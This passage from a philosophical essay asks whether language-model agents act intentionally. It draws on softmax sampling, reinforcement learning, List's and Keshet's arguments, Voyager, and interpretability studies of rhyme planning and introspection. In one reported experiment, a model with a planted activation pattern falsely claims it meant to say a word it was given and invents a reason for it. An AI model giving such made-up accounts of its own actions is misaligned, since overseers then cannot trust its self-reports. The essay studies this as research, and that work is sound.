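A functionalist can explain the two cases differently. Sally connects what she is doing with gardens, seeds and scent, and would be horrified to learn the truth. Suppose that Robby's central system likewise connects its target with medicine, so that news of a cured disease would change its plans but news about the price of solvents wouldn't. That would be a reason to say that it still wants C1, and that the modules distort what passes between it and the world. This reply needs facts about Robby's internal organisation, so it isn't available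 to someone who thinks, as Anderson quotes Jaegwon Kim saying, that intentional states depend on behaviour alone. *Artificial Moral Patients* proposes another functional criterion, that true intentional systems are systematically flexible, and suggests watching for such systems among exploratory robots.

If function can't make a thought be about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, it isn't clear how experience can. Those who appeal to experience can reply that it simply has that content, but this assumes what they set out to explain. Some uncertainty about content may also be harmless. If the backup program is trying to free space, we don't need to know whether it represents the old backup as a file or as a set of disk sectors to ask whether it is deleting the backup on purpose.

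Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland causes more trouble for the theory. She takes her passport on purpose, and an unfelt belief helps explain why. An advocate who says this belief derives its content from conscious thoughts accepts that derivative content can be enough for intentional action. The advocate can insist that the content must come from the agent's own consciousness and not a programmer's, but must then defend the borrowed-purpose claim for meaning as well.

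### Possible agents and existing machines

Many philosophers who think that an unconscious machine could act intentionally deny that existing machines do. Formosa and colleagues hold that basic agency doesn't require consciousness, and give the example of a bacterium that adjusts its movements to stay alive. They deny that current AI has even this kind of agency, because it pursues objectives that people set in advance. But the bacterium didn't choose the goal of survival either. They treat it as an agent because its goal serves its own continued existence. This criterion is closer to Barandiaran's requirement than to a requirement of independence.

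They also compare AI systems to people raised under oppression who can't critically revise the values others have imposed on them. The comparison supports their claim that such systems lack full autonomy, but not the claim that the systems lack intentions, since the office worker's deletion was intentional even though her priorities came from others.

Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), reaches a similar verdict for different reasons. She argues that the language models and reward-learning systems existing at the time of writing lack the capacity for intentional action. On her view they have no mental states, because they have neither the patterns of behaviour that interpretationists require nor the right internal representations. So she accepts the objection's conclusion about those systems but rejects its appeal to consciousness. New evidence about how a model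 behaves or what it represents could overturn her verdict, even if it remained unknown whether the model feels anything.

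## Whether a language model that samples its next step chooses it: arguments since 2023

Semler denied that the language models of her time had mental states. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from how such models produce their output. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random draw usually determines which piece comes next. One could argue that an agent that deletes a backup because of such a draw does not choose to delete it, just as dice do not choose the number they show.

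### From scores to an action

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token it could add. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of option *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*) over all options *j*

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a language model now runs the backup agent and has only three possible next steps, with scores of 2.0 for deletion and 1.0 and 0.1 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21. The probability of deletion is therefore 7.39 ÷ 11.21, or about 0.66.

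| Next step | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always take the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backup | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Ask the user | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

To sample at temperature 1, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. The agent deletes the backup if the number is below 0.66, asks the user if it is between 0.66 and 0.90, and otherwise does nothing. A lower temperature makes the most probable option more likely. Engineers can also exclude unlikely options before the draw. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.8 excludes doing nothing, and the software rescales the other two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

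The model only produces text. It can delete a file because other software finds commands written in an agreed format, known as tool calls, and runs them. The software then adds the result, such as a message that the file is locked, to the text from which the model computes its next scores.

A real command takes many tokens, and agents often write out some reasoning first. ReAct, a 2023 system that *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes, alternates between generating thoughts or plans and taking actions. Suppose the backup agent has written that a newer backup exists and the old one can be deleted. The probability that it then issues the delete command might be 0.99. Sampling at that point has little effect on whether the agent deletes the backup, so if the agent made a choice, it did so earlier.

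Some agents also keep records that outlast any single draw. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents with files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The surrounding program gives these sentences their roles by specifying how the model uses them to determine what the agent does. An entry such as "free some space before midnight" can therefore influence every later set of scores, much as a stored plan influences later reasoning in Bratman's theory.

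### Keshet's argument

Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is about moral responsibility, but two of its premises also bear on intention. The argument runs:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
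4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attribution.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet defines a commitment as something an agent takes on as its own and can later recognise that it has kept or broken. A person who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet compares language models to the thermometer because, on his account, they compute each output without referring to themselves or taking the output as their own. This claim is close to step 4 of the objection.

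Keshet supports the fourth premise, the one that matters for intention, partly with Searle's view that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding. He adds Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only with other symbols. Keshet thinks models trained on text are such systems. He accepts that some models also process images and sound, but cites studies in which text dominates their output and they describe things that aren't there.

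This argument is weaker for an agent that uses tools, a case Keshet doesn't discuss. The backup agent's command deletes a real file, and if the command fails, the error message comes from the disk. The agent receives the message as text, but the text depends on what happened to the file. That may not be enough for grounding, but a system whose symbols change things and register the results isn't confined to relations between symbols.

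Keshet extends his conclusion to reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before an answer. Some generate several candidate answers and pick the most frequent. He argues that such a model doesn't understand the candidates as competing reasons or endorse the one it picks as its own conclusion.

Keshet answers four objections in an appendix. Against the intentional stance, he says that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't give the beliefs any meaning for the system. His answer to functionalism is less convincing. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states. Keshet replies that matching another system's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can accept this, because two systems with the same inputs and outputs may be organised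 differently inside.

The third objection comes from compatibilists, who think an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as the agent responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a language model's behaviour. But behaviour governed by correlations may also respond to reasons. Suppose someone tells the backup agent that the old backup is the only copy, and the score for deletion falls from 2.0 to −1.0. The probability of deletion drops from 0.66 to 0.09, and asking the user becomes the most likely step at 0.65. If irrelevant news, such as the colour of the server's case, doesn't change the scores, the agent's behaviour tracks a good reason against deletion, even if training instilled the tendency through statistics. Keshet also requires the agent to recognise reasons as reasons, but this requirement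 would disqualify the dog that digs up its bone.

The last objection is that language models produce sophisticated moral reasoning. Keshet answers that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, though they can usually see the problem when someone points it out. Researchers could test whether a model can reconcile the two statements when shown both, but Keshet reports no such test.

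### With the sampling switched off

Engineers can remove the random draw and have the agent always take the option with the highest score, a setting called greedy decoding. The backup agent would then delete the file every time the scores were the same. Keshet doesn't mention randomness in his premises, so his argument applies equally to this agent. He counts greedy decoding as a standard way to generate text and says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism as such.

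Keshet's point about sampling does rebut the claim that a model must be choosing because it gives different answers to the same question. Dice rolls vary too, so variability is no evidence of choice. But a random draw doesn't rule out choice either. The model computes its scores before the draw, so if it evaluates its options at all, it does so in arriving at 2.0 and 1.0. Keshet needs his other arguments to show that this isn't evaluation.

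Sampling may nevertheless affect which of an agent's acts are intentional. In Schurger's model of spontaneous movement, noise determined when a woman pressed a button she had already decided to press, but in the backup agent it can determine what the agent does. If the draw falls between 0.66 and 0.90, the agent asks the user, and nothing in its goals explains why it asked when deletion had the higher score. Asking may still be intentional. A woman who slightly prefers one of two films may pick the other on a whim and still see it on purpose, because she had a reason to see it. Asking the user likewise serves the agent's goal of freeing space. Doing nothing doesn't serve that goal, so if the draw selects it, the result is more like a slip of the tongue than a decision.

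Making the agent deterministic would remove such slips. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that we want the relation between reasons and decisions to be highly reliable, and that deterministic mechanisms might provide that reliability. Incompatibilists think determinism rules out free will, and many of them also require that a free agent be able to act otherwise while all the physical facts stay the same.

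Ordinary sampling wouldn't satisfy them either, because most software computes its "random" numbers from a stored number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. In any case, their condition is for freedom, not for acting on purpose.

### Training on sampled outputs

Keshet also appeals to how engineers train language models. In his account, the model learns to predict the next token of texts that people wrote, and at each step it receives the preceding words from the text, even if it would have written different ones. He says that sampling plays no part in training, and concludes that the model's competence comes from pattern recognition rather than any grasp of meaning.

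This fairly describes the first stage of training but leaves out a later one. Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), notes that OpenAI also tuned ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own outputs and receives a reward based on how good they are, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

The three-option example shows how a sampled output can affect training. Suppose the draw makes the backup agent ask the user, and the agent earns a reward of 1. In a simple version of the method, training then raises the score of the option taken by 1 minus its probability and lowers the score of each other option by that other option's own probability.

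| Next step | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backup | 2.0 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ask the user | 1.0 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The agent now prefers to ask because a random draw led it to ask and the result was good. It did not learn from human text that asking was the right continuation. In a real model, training adjusts the internal parameters that produce the scores, so the effect can spread to other situations.

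Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), argues that this difference in training matters to agency. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct outputs, as a language model does when it learns to predict human text. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, but Butlin holds that only systems trained by reinforcement are agents. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, so it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Supervised systems, he says, merely learn to produce better outputs in response to individual inputs.

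A language-model agent fits this description best if its developers rewarded it for completing long tasks. An early step, such as listing the files, is then valuable because of what it lets the agent do later. A model rewarded only for single replies has less opportunity to learn which early steps help later, though each token it writes still affects the ones after it.

So Keshet's account of training doesn't fit models that learned from their own sampled outputs, and his inference from next-token prediction to mere pattern recognition doesn't apply to them. His fourth premise could still be true. He could say that people set the rewards, but this repeats the borrowed-purpose claim, for which the trained sheepdog is a difficulty. Or he could say that changing an agent's scores doesn't make the agent's actions its own in the way a commitment requires. That reply doesn't depend on how engineers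 train the model, but it relies mostly on the notion of ownership.

### Choosing as a fact at a higher level

Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects no trace of choice in the underlying algorithm. His three conditions for free will are:

- intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires
- alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it
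- causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does

The first and third conditions together come close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason. List defines a desire broadly, as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states, which may be numerical. The scores in the original backup program are at least candidates for desires under that definition.

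List's main argument is that a system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A neurologist may do best to describe a voter as a mass of cells exchanging electrical signals, but a political scientist explaining why she voted for one party and not another needs to know what she wanted and believed. Similarly, an AI system's algorithm can be described completely at its own level, and it can still be true at a higher level that the system has goals. List treats the success of an explanation in terms of goals as evidence that the system has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Dennett, by contrast, sometimes treats such success as all there is to being an agent.

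He considers the objection that language models have no stable beliefs because they give inconsistent answers when users reword a question. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict tokens might develop beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict tokens. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

The second condition seems to exclude any deterministic program. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. In the backup agent's case, only one next step is possible given the exact state of the computer, including the seed of the agent's random number generator. But if we know only that the agent wants to free space, believes the disk is full and has three options, it could take any of them next. List thinks that only these higher-level possibilities matter for choice.

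But the same is true of a tossed coin. Its exact motion determines how it lands, while the description "someone tossed a fair coin" leaves both heads and tails possible. So higher-level alternative possibilities are far too common to distinguish choosers from other things. List requires all three conditions together, and the first excludes the coin.

Some simple programs also seem to pass. A chess computer considers the legal moves and makes the one that scores best. List doesn't want to credit it with free will, because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a device with a rule that takes each position to the next. He would ascribe choice only where that gives a clearly better explanation. The chess computer is a harder case than he suggests, since the only practical way to state its rule may be to say that it picks the highest-scoring move. List mentions in a footnote that someone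 might argue this. The original backup program, with its three rows of numbers, is simple enough that his verdict is plausible.

He also considers the objection that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He suggests that they may be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. And a drone that watched a coastline for months and responded to threats nobody had defined in advance would be taking the initiative.

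### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that puts the nothing-left-over claim in its most rigorous form. He directed it at people who think that mental states depend on physical states of the brain but aren't identical with them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. An event with one sufficient cause has no other, separate cause at the same time, except in special cases such as two bullets that each kill a man at the same moment.
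3. Ordinary actions aren't special cases of this kind.
4. An intention is distinct from the physical state that realises it.
5. So the intention doesn't cause the bodily movement.

According to this argument, the exact electrical state of the backup agent's computer is enough to cause the deletion, so a separate goal of freeing space plays no causal role. The same reasoning applies to a woman's brain and her raised arm, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people.

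One response is to give up the fourth premise and say that the intention *is* the physical state, or the state's playing a certain role. Kim himself thought that beliefs and desires could keep their effects in roughly this way. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he argued that we can define them by what they do, but that the felt qualities of experience resist such definition and may have no effects of their own. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to combine Kim's argument with the missing-ingredient claim, because on his view the ingredient the machine lacks is the one most likely to have no effects in people.

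List keeps the fourth premise and rejects the second. With Peter Menzies, he had argued in 2009 that we should think of a cause as something that makes a difference. In List's version, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the person wouldn't perform the action.
2. With that state, she would also perform it in other similar circumstances.

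Suppose the backup agent, with its sampling switched off, could be in any of four exact physical states.

| Exact state of the computer | Does the agent have the goal of freeing space? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Deletes the backup |
| B | Yes | Deletes the backup |
| C | No | Keeps the backup |
| D | No | Keeps the backup |

The computer is in state A when the agent deletes the file. State A is sufficient for the deletion, but if the computer hadn't been in A, it might easily have been in state B, perhaps with the same information stored in a different part of its memory. The agent would still have deleted the file, so A fails the first condition. The agent's goal meets both conditions, because the agent deletes the file if it has the goal and keeps it otherwise. A user who wants to save her backup would do better to change the agent's instructions than to change individual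 memory cells.

A defender of Kim can reply that this shows only what the deletion varies with. On their view, to cause something is to bring it about, and state A brought about the deletion. The two sides disagree about what causation is. But on this stricter view, people's goals don't cause their movements either, unless the goals are identical with states of their brains. Anyone who accepts that identity for people needs a reason not to accept it for machines.

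List has answered the objection that a higher-level state would have no causal role left, but the difference-making test doesn't show that the agent's state is an *intention*. A low thermostat reading makes a difference to whether the heating comes on, but few people would call it an intention.

Under List's second condition, sampling weakens the case that the agent controls what it does. At temperature 1, the agent deletes the backup in about 66 out of 100 runs with the same goal and the same scores. In the other 34 it has the goal but doesn't delete the backup, so strictly speaking the goal isn't the difference-making cause of the deletion. The number of deletions rises to 86 at temperature 0.5 and to 100 with greedy decoding, which switches off the sampling. One could relax the condition and require only that the goal make the action much more likely. Even then, if sampling matters to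 agency here, it does so by weakening the agent's control, and engineers can remove it with a single setting.

### Voyager's goals

List wanted to set out the criteria and didn't try to settle whether existing systems meet them. Frank Martela of Aalto University argued in 2025 that some do. His main example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The developers' summary, which Stephen Downes quotes on his website, lists three components:

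- an automatic curriculum, which proposes tasks so as to maximise exploration
- a growing library of skills, which Voyager stores as program code and can use again
- a prompting procedure, which feeds the results of its actions, any errors in its code and its own checks back to the language model

Voyager sets itself a task, writes code for it, and revises the code if it fails. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela holds that the only viable way to explain this behaviour is to suppose that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this *functional* free will, which we ascribe to a system when we need to do so to understand and predict it from the outside. He says functional free will entails neither consciousness nor *physical* free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List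 doesn't draw this contrast because it could make functional free will look like a lesser kind. For him, free will belongs only to the level at which we describe agents.

Martela's claim that no other explanation is viable seems too strong. An engineer can explain a good deal of what Voyager does by describing its components. For example, the curriculum proposed a task, the model wrote code, the code failed, and the error message went into the next prompt. This explanation has to include the task, but it doesn't mention beliefs or desires. Martela has a better case when the question is why Voyager wrote one piece of code and not another, which is much harder to explain without mentioning what the code was for.

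His second example, an assassin drone called Spitenik, is fictional. It helps show what his criteria imply, but it isn't evidence about existing drones.

Voyager is useful for thinking about borrowed purposes because its developers gave it only the general aim of exploring, and it generated the particular aims itself. Developers may still be responsible for what such agents do. In an interview with ZME Science, Martela compared developers to the owner of a dog that attacks a child, who remains responsible although we also blame the dog.

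### Asking for more than a good explanation

People also explain things that aren't agents by ascribing goals to them. In a 1944 experiment that Wong cites, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily saw agency in moving geometric figures. Several philosophers have therefore looked for something inside the system.

According to Butlin (2023), systems trained by reinforcement learning in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Some of them also use a model of their environment to search through the likely consequences of different actions. Butlin argues that we may reasonably say these systems act for reasons.

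The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose one backup agent has learned to delete old files whenever the disk is full. Another predicts what each option would lead to, and picks deletion because it would let the job finish. If someone cancels the job while the disk is still full, the first agent keeps deleting until further training changes its habit, while the second predicts that deletion would achieve nothing and stops. The second agent's behaviour depends on what the deletion is for, as Anscombe's order of means and ends requires. Similarly, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and allows that artificial systems may have it.

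Neither criterion mentions feeling. It is harder to say whether a language-model agent meets them. The agent can write that deleting a file would free 40 gigabytes, but this prediction counts as forward search only if it affects what the agent does next. An agent might also search in its internal computations without writing anything.

Leonard Dung's 2024 account treats agency as something systems have to different degrees and in different respects, so we can compare them in detail without first sorting them into agents and non-agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* also recommends thinking of agency as having several dimensions, each of which may be more or less developed. This approach suits the programs in this debate. The original backup program compares options but keeps no plans. The version that resists revising its decisions keeps a plan but doesn't invent tasks. Voyager invents tasks,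 but they serve an aim its developers chose.

Treating intention as a matter of degree doesn't settle the dispute over consciousness. Someone who thinks intention requires experience can accept every comparison and still say that a system without experience has no intentions, however developed it is in other respects. She would still have to explain why experience is a requirement rather than one more dimension on which systems differ.

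Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, is more restrictive. She questions whether language models are agents and proposes to reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". Her criterion captures something that a goal and a search procedure may leave out, and it naturally describes what seems to be missing when a random draw decides. But being "up to" a system is close to what we wanted to explain. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, yet people who doubted that the deletion was up to the agent will probably still doubt it.

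Wong asks whether artificial systems can act at all. Philosophers of action usually start with a healthy adult and ask which of her movements are actions. Wong calls this the problem of action and separates it from the problem of agenthood, which is whether a system can act. For machines, the problem of agenthood comes first, because if a system can't act, none of its behaviour is action.

This limits what we can conclude from the contrast between the backup program's ordinary deletion of a file and the crash that destroyed the same file by accident. Wong grants that we can draw a similar contrast between an output a system has learned to produce and one caused by a faulty circuit, but this doesn't yet show that the system is active in any substantial sense when it produces the learned output. A washing machine that empties itself at the end of its cycle differs from one that leaks, and we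 don't conclude that the first acted on purpose.

Wong describes two approaches to the problem of agenthood. In an *architectural* approach, we start from clear cases of agents and look for the internal organisation that makes them agents, such as a capacity for reasoning, a central nervous system or a living body that maintains itself. This risks excluding unfamiliar kinds of agent just because they are unfamiliar. *Behavioural* approaches, such as Turing's test and Dennett's intentional stance, rely on behaviour alone and risk counting too many things as agents. Wong thinks we need both, and that even if a system's behaviour gave us good reason to call it an agent, we would stop doing so if we discovered that nothing in its architecture could plausibly make it one.

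Wong's test case is ChatGPT. In one study, people who talked with GPT-4, a model OpenAI had used in ChatGPT, judged it to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for actual humans. ChatGPT's training by reinforcement also suggests that it has goals of its own in some sense. Wong weighed this evidence against its poor results on ARC, visual puzzles that test abstraction and reasoning. He argued that people's general abilities, such as conversation, depend on more specific ones, but ChatGPT seemed to have the general ability without them.

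That evidence is now out of date, because later models score much higher on the original version of the test. A high test score removes one of Wong's reasons for doubt, but it is more behavioural evidence, and he also wanted to know how the architecture produces the behaviour. The scores of 2.0 for deletion and 1.0 for asking don't explain this, because they could come from comparing what each step would achieve or from a tendency to write whatever usually follows a message about a full disk. Finding out which requires examining the computation that produced them.

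## What has been found inside language models before and after they act: experiments since 2025

Researchers can examine a language model's computation more closely than they can examine a brain, because they can record the numbers the model calculates, change some of them and run it again. If a model has a state that functions as an intention, that state should form before the act and guide it. It should also help the model tell afterwards what it did on purpose from what happened by accident. Several groups have looked for such states since 2025. Most of the acts they studied were small, like writing a word, but a model produces more consequential acts, such as a command to delete a backup, in the same way.

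### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to write most of the second line without planning the ending and to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the last word.

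Each unit in a language model takes part in many unrelated tasks, so recording the units directly reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They traced "rabbit" back through these features and found that it originated partly at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

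To find out whether the model used these features, the researchers changed them in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and planted "green", a word from another poem, which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write phrases that lead up to the word, such as "like a". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers planted "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the planted word 70 per cent of the time. The second line of one poem about moonlight originally ended with "the peaceful night". With "green" planted, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

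The model represents an ending before it writes the line, and that representation guides the whole line. In Bratman's account, plans also prompt reasoning about means, and writing "like a" to make room for "rabbit" is a small example. But a plan should settle what to do, and at the line break "habit" was still active alongside "rabbit". The researchers also didn't test whether the model would keep its choice if a slightly better rhyme became available halfway through the line.

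"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the substitute model used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation missed some of these features, or Haiku doesn't always plan. The tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are successes. The study is therefore good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often.

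### Having the information and using it

Other researchers have looked for planning in models whose parameters are public. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a representation of a future word is a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word later and to prepare for it. Being able to read the future word from the model's internal activity isn't enough. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could probably predict its later outputs from its current state, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

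Researchers gave five Qwen-3 models of different sizes prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five helped models on examples they had got wrong, but doing the same to randomly chosen features did not.

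The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Planting a new rhyme at the end of the first line changed the larger models' rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words had. *What's the plan?* also reports that researchers can change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by steering the internal activity of many different models. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this would count as planning only if the model also prepared for the new ending.

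*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows most clearly the difference between having information and using it. Ma and Rui trained simple decoders, called probes, to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The probes worked better on larger models in all three families they tested. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, although the main test used only five pairs of prompts and the true figure could plausibly lie between 48 and 78 per cent. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models kept using the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme.

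Language models therefore do not generally plan their rhymes at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is rare because a model training on human text is given the correct next word whatever it predicted, so it loses little by failing to plan. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes and may be under more pressure to plan. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Butlin's view that reinforcement learning is what produces agents.

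### Intending an ending or expecting it

Some evidence that later training matters comes from G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They compared models trained only to predict text with models that had also been through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They measured a model's uncertainty about its next token by its entropy, *H*:

*H* = −(the sum of *p* ln *p* over all options)

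Here *p* is the probability of each option. When the backup agent gives its three options probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the entropy is about 0.85. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.11, and sampling would hardly affect what the agent did.

G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models answering an open-ended question have largely settled on a topic before they produce the first token. If experimenters start the answer on a different topic, the model's entropy rises. G. and Lindsey call the settled topic a "cached intention". In another test, five post-trained models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This effect was essentially absent in the smallest models and in those without post-training.

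The word "intention" may be too strong. Someone who expects a detective story to end with an arrest is surprised if it doesn't, but she never intended the arrest. G. and Lindsey trace part of the entropy effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token is, as one would expect if the model were only predicting.

Anscombe's shopping list example suggests a way to tell an intention from a prediction. A prediction that fails should be revised, whereas someone who hasn't done what they intended has a reason to correct what they did. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that when they inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preference into its answer, the model often returned to that preference, even when it didn't report that the text was foreign. This looks more like correcting an action than revising a prediction.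 However, the model may have considered the question again rather than held on to an earlier choice.

### Disowning a word and claiming it

After an act, an intention helps an agent tell what she did from what merely happened to her. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first released in October 2025, tested this in several Claude models. The experiment went as follows:

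1. The model reads a sentence, and the experimenter asks it to say the word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter replaces its reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether it meant to say "bread" or whether that was an accident.

The model typically answers, correctly, that it was an accident. It could work this out as an onlooker could, by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" is an unlikely reply, or it could rely on what its own earlier activity had been leading up to. To separate these possibilities, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that occurs when the model is about to talk about bread. In a second version of the experiment, Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while it read the original sentence, before the forced reply. The words of the conversation were unchanged, but the model became less likely to call "bread" an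 accident. Sometimes it said it had intended the word and made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey tried 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Planting the concept after the forced reply did not have the same effect either. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the planted pattern had not overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many of the other models.

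Someone who had only the transcript would have no reason to judge the two versions differently, so the model's answer depends partly on its own earlier processing. This makes the answer a little like what Anscombe called knowledge without observation. It also bears on Baker's first-person condition, because the "I" in the answer is connected to the model's past states and not just to a name.

But the model's claim that it meant to write "bread" is wrong, because the experimenter supplied the word and the planted pattern did nothing to produce it. In Davidson's example, the climber's desire at least caused his movement. The model seems to check whether the word matches its earlier internal state, not whether that state produced the word. In ordinary use, a word that matches the state was usually produced by it, so the check would usually give the right answer.

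The experiment also can't distinguish having bread in mind from intending to say "bread", because the task was to say whatever came to mind. A better test would be to ask the model to think of one word and say another. If it then said it hadn't meant to say the word it had only thought of, its answers would depend on something closer to an intention.

Lindsey warns that these abilities are highly unreliable, that the mechanisms behind them may be shallow, and that planting patterns puts a model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

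### What the replications tested

Most of the follow-up work concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Lindsey told a model that someone might plant a "thought" in its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported one.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection result in Qwen-32B, an open model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier replication by Vogel in a related model, and a variant by Godet in which a model still did better than chance on a task that didn't call for a yes-or-no answer. The variant addresses the concern that planting a pattern might simply make a model more inclined to say yes.

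*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment extensively in open models. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, though the paper's controls could not explain all of the apparent introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises a related criticism that models detect something odd but can't reliably identify the concept, and often guess common words. It also raises a deeper doubt, that a model may react to an irregularity and then report it, as a car's warning light does, without representing its own state.

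A reaction to irregularity could also explain much of the "bread" experiment. "Bread" is an odd reply to the sentence, but it is less odd when the concept is already active, so the model would be less likely to disown it. The reaction would have to depend on content, though, because planting an unrelated concept doesn't make the model accept "bread". None of these replications repeated the "bread" experiment, so Lindsey's result remains less secure than the finding that models sometimes detect planted concepts.

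### Outcomes of the option not taken

According to several accounts of agency discussed above, an agent chooses an act by working out where each alternative would lead. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs of this in Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Sion gave the model descriptions of small mazes, had it choose between two first moves, A and B, and tested whether its activity just before the answer carried information about where the move it didn't choose would have led.

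The first test measured whether a probe could identify a particular stop on the route the model did not choose. The probe had to be right in both mazes of a related pair, and it succeeded in 2 per cent of 293 pairs. A simple program that used only features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5 per cent, so the test failed by the standard Sion had set in advance. But the probe could not reliably identify even place names stated in the maze description, so its failure is weak evidence about the model.

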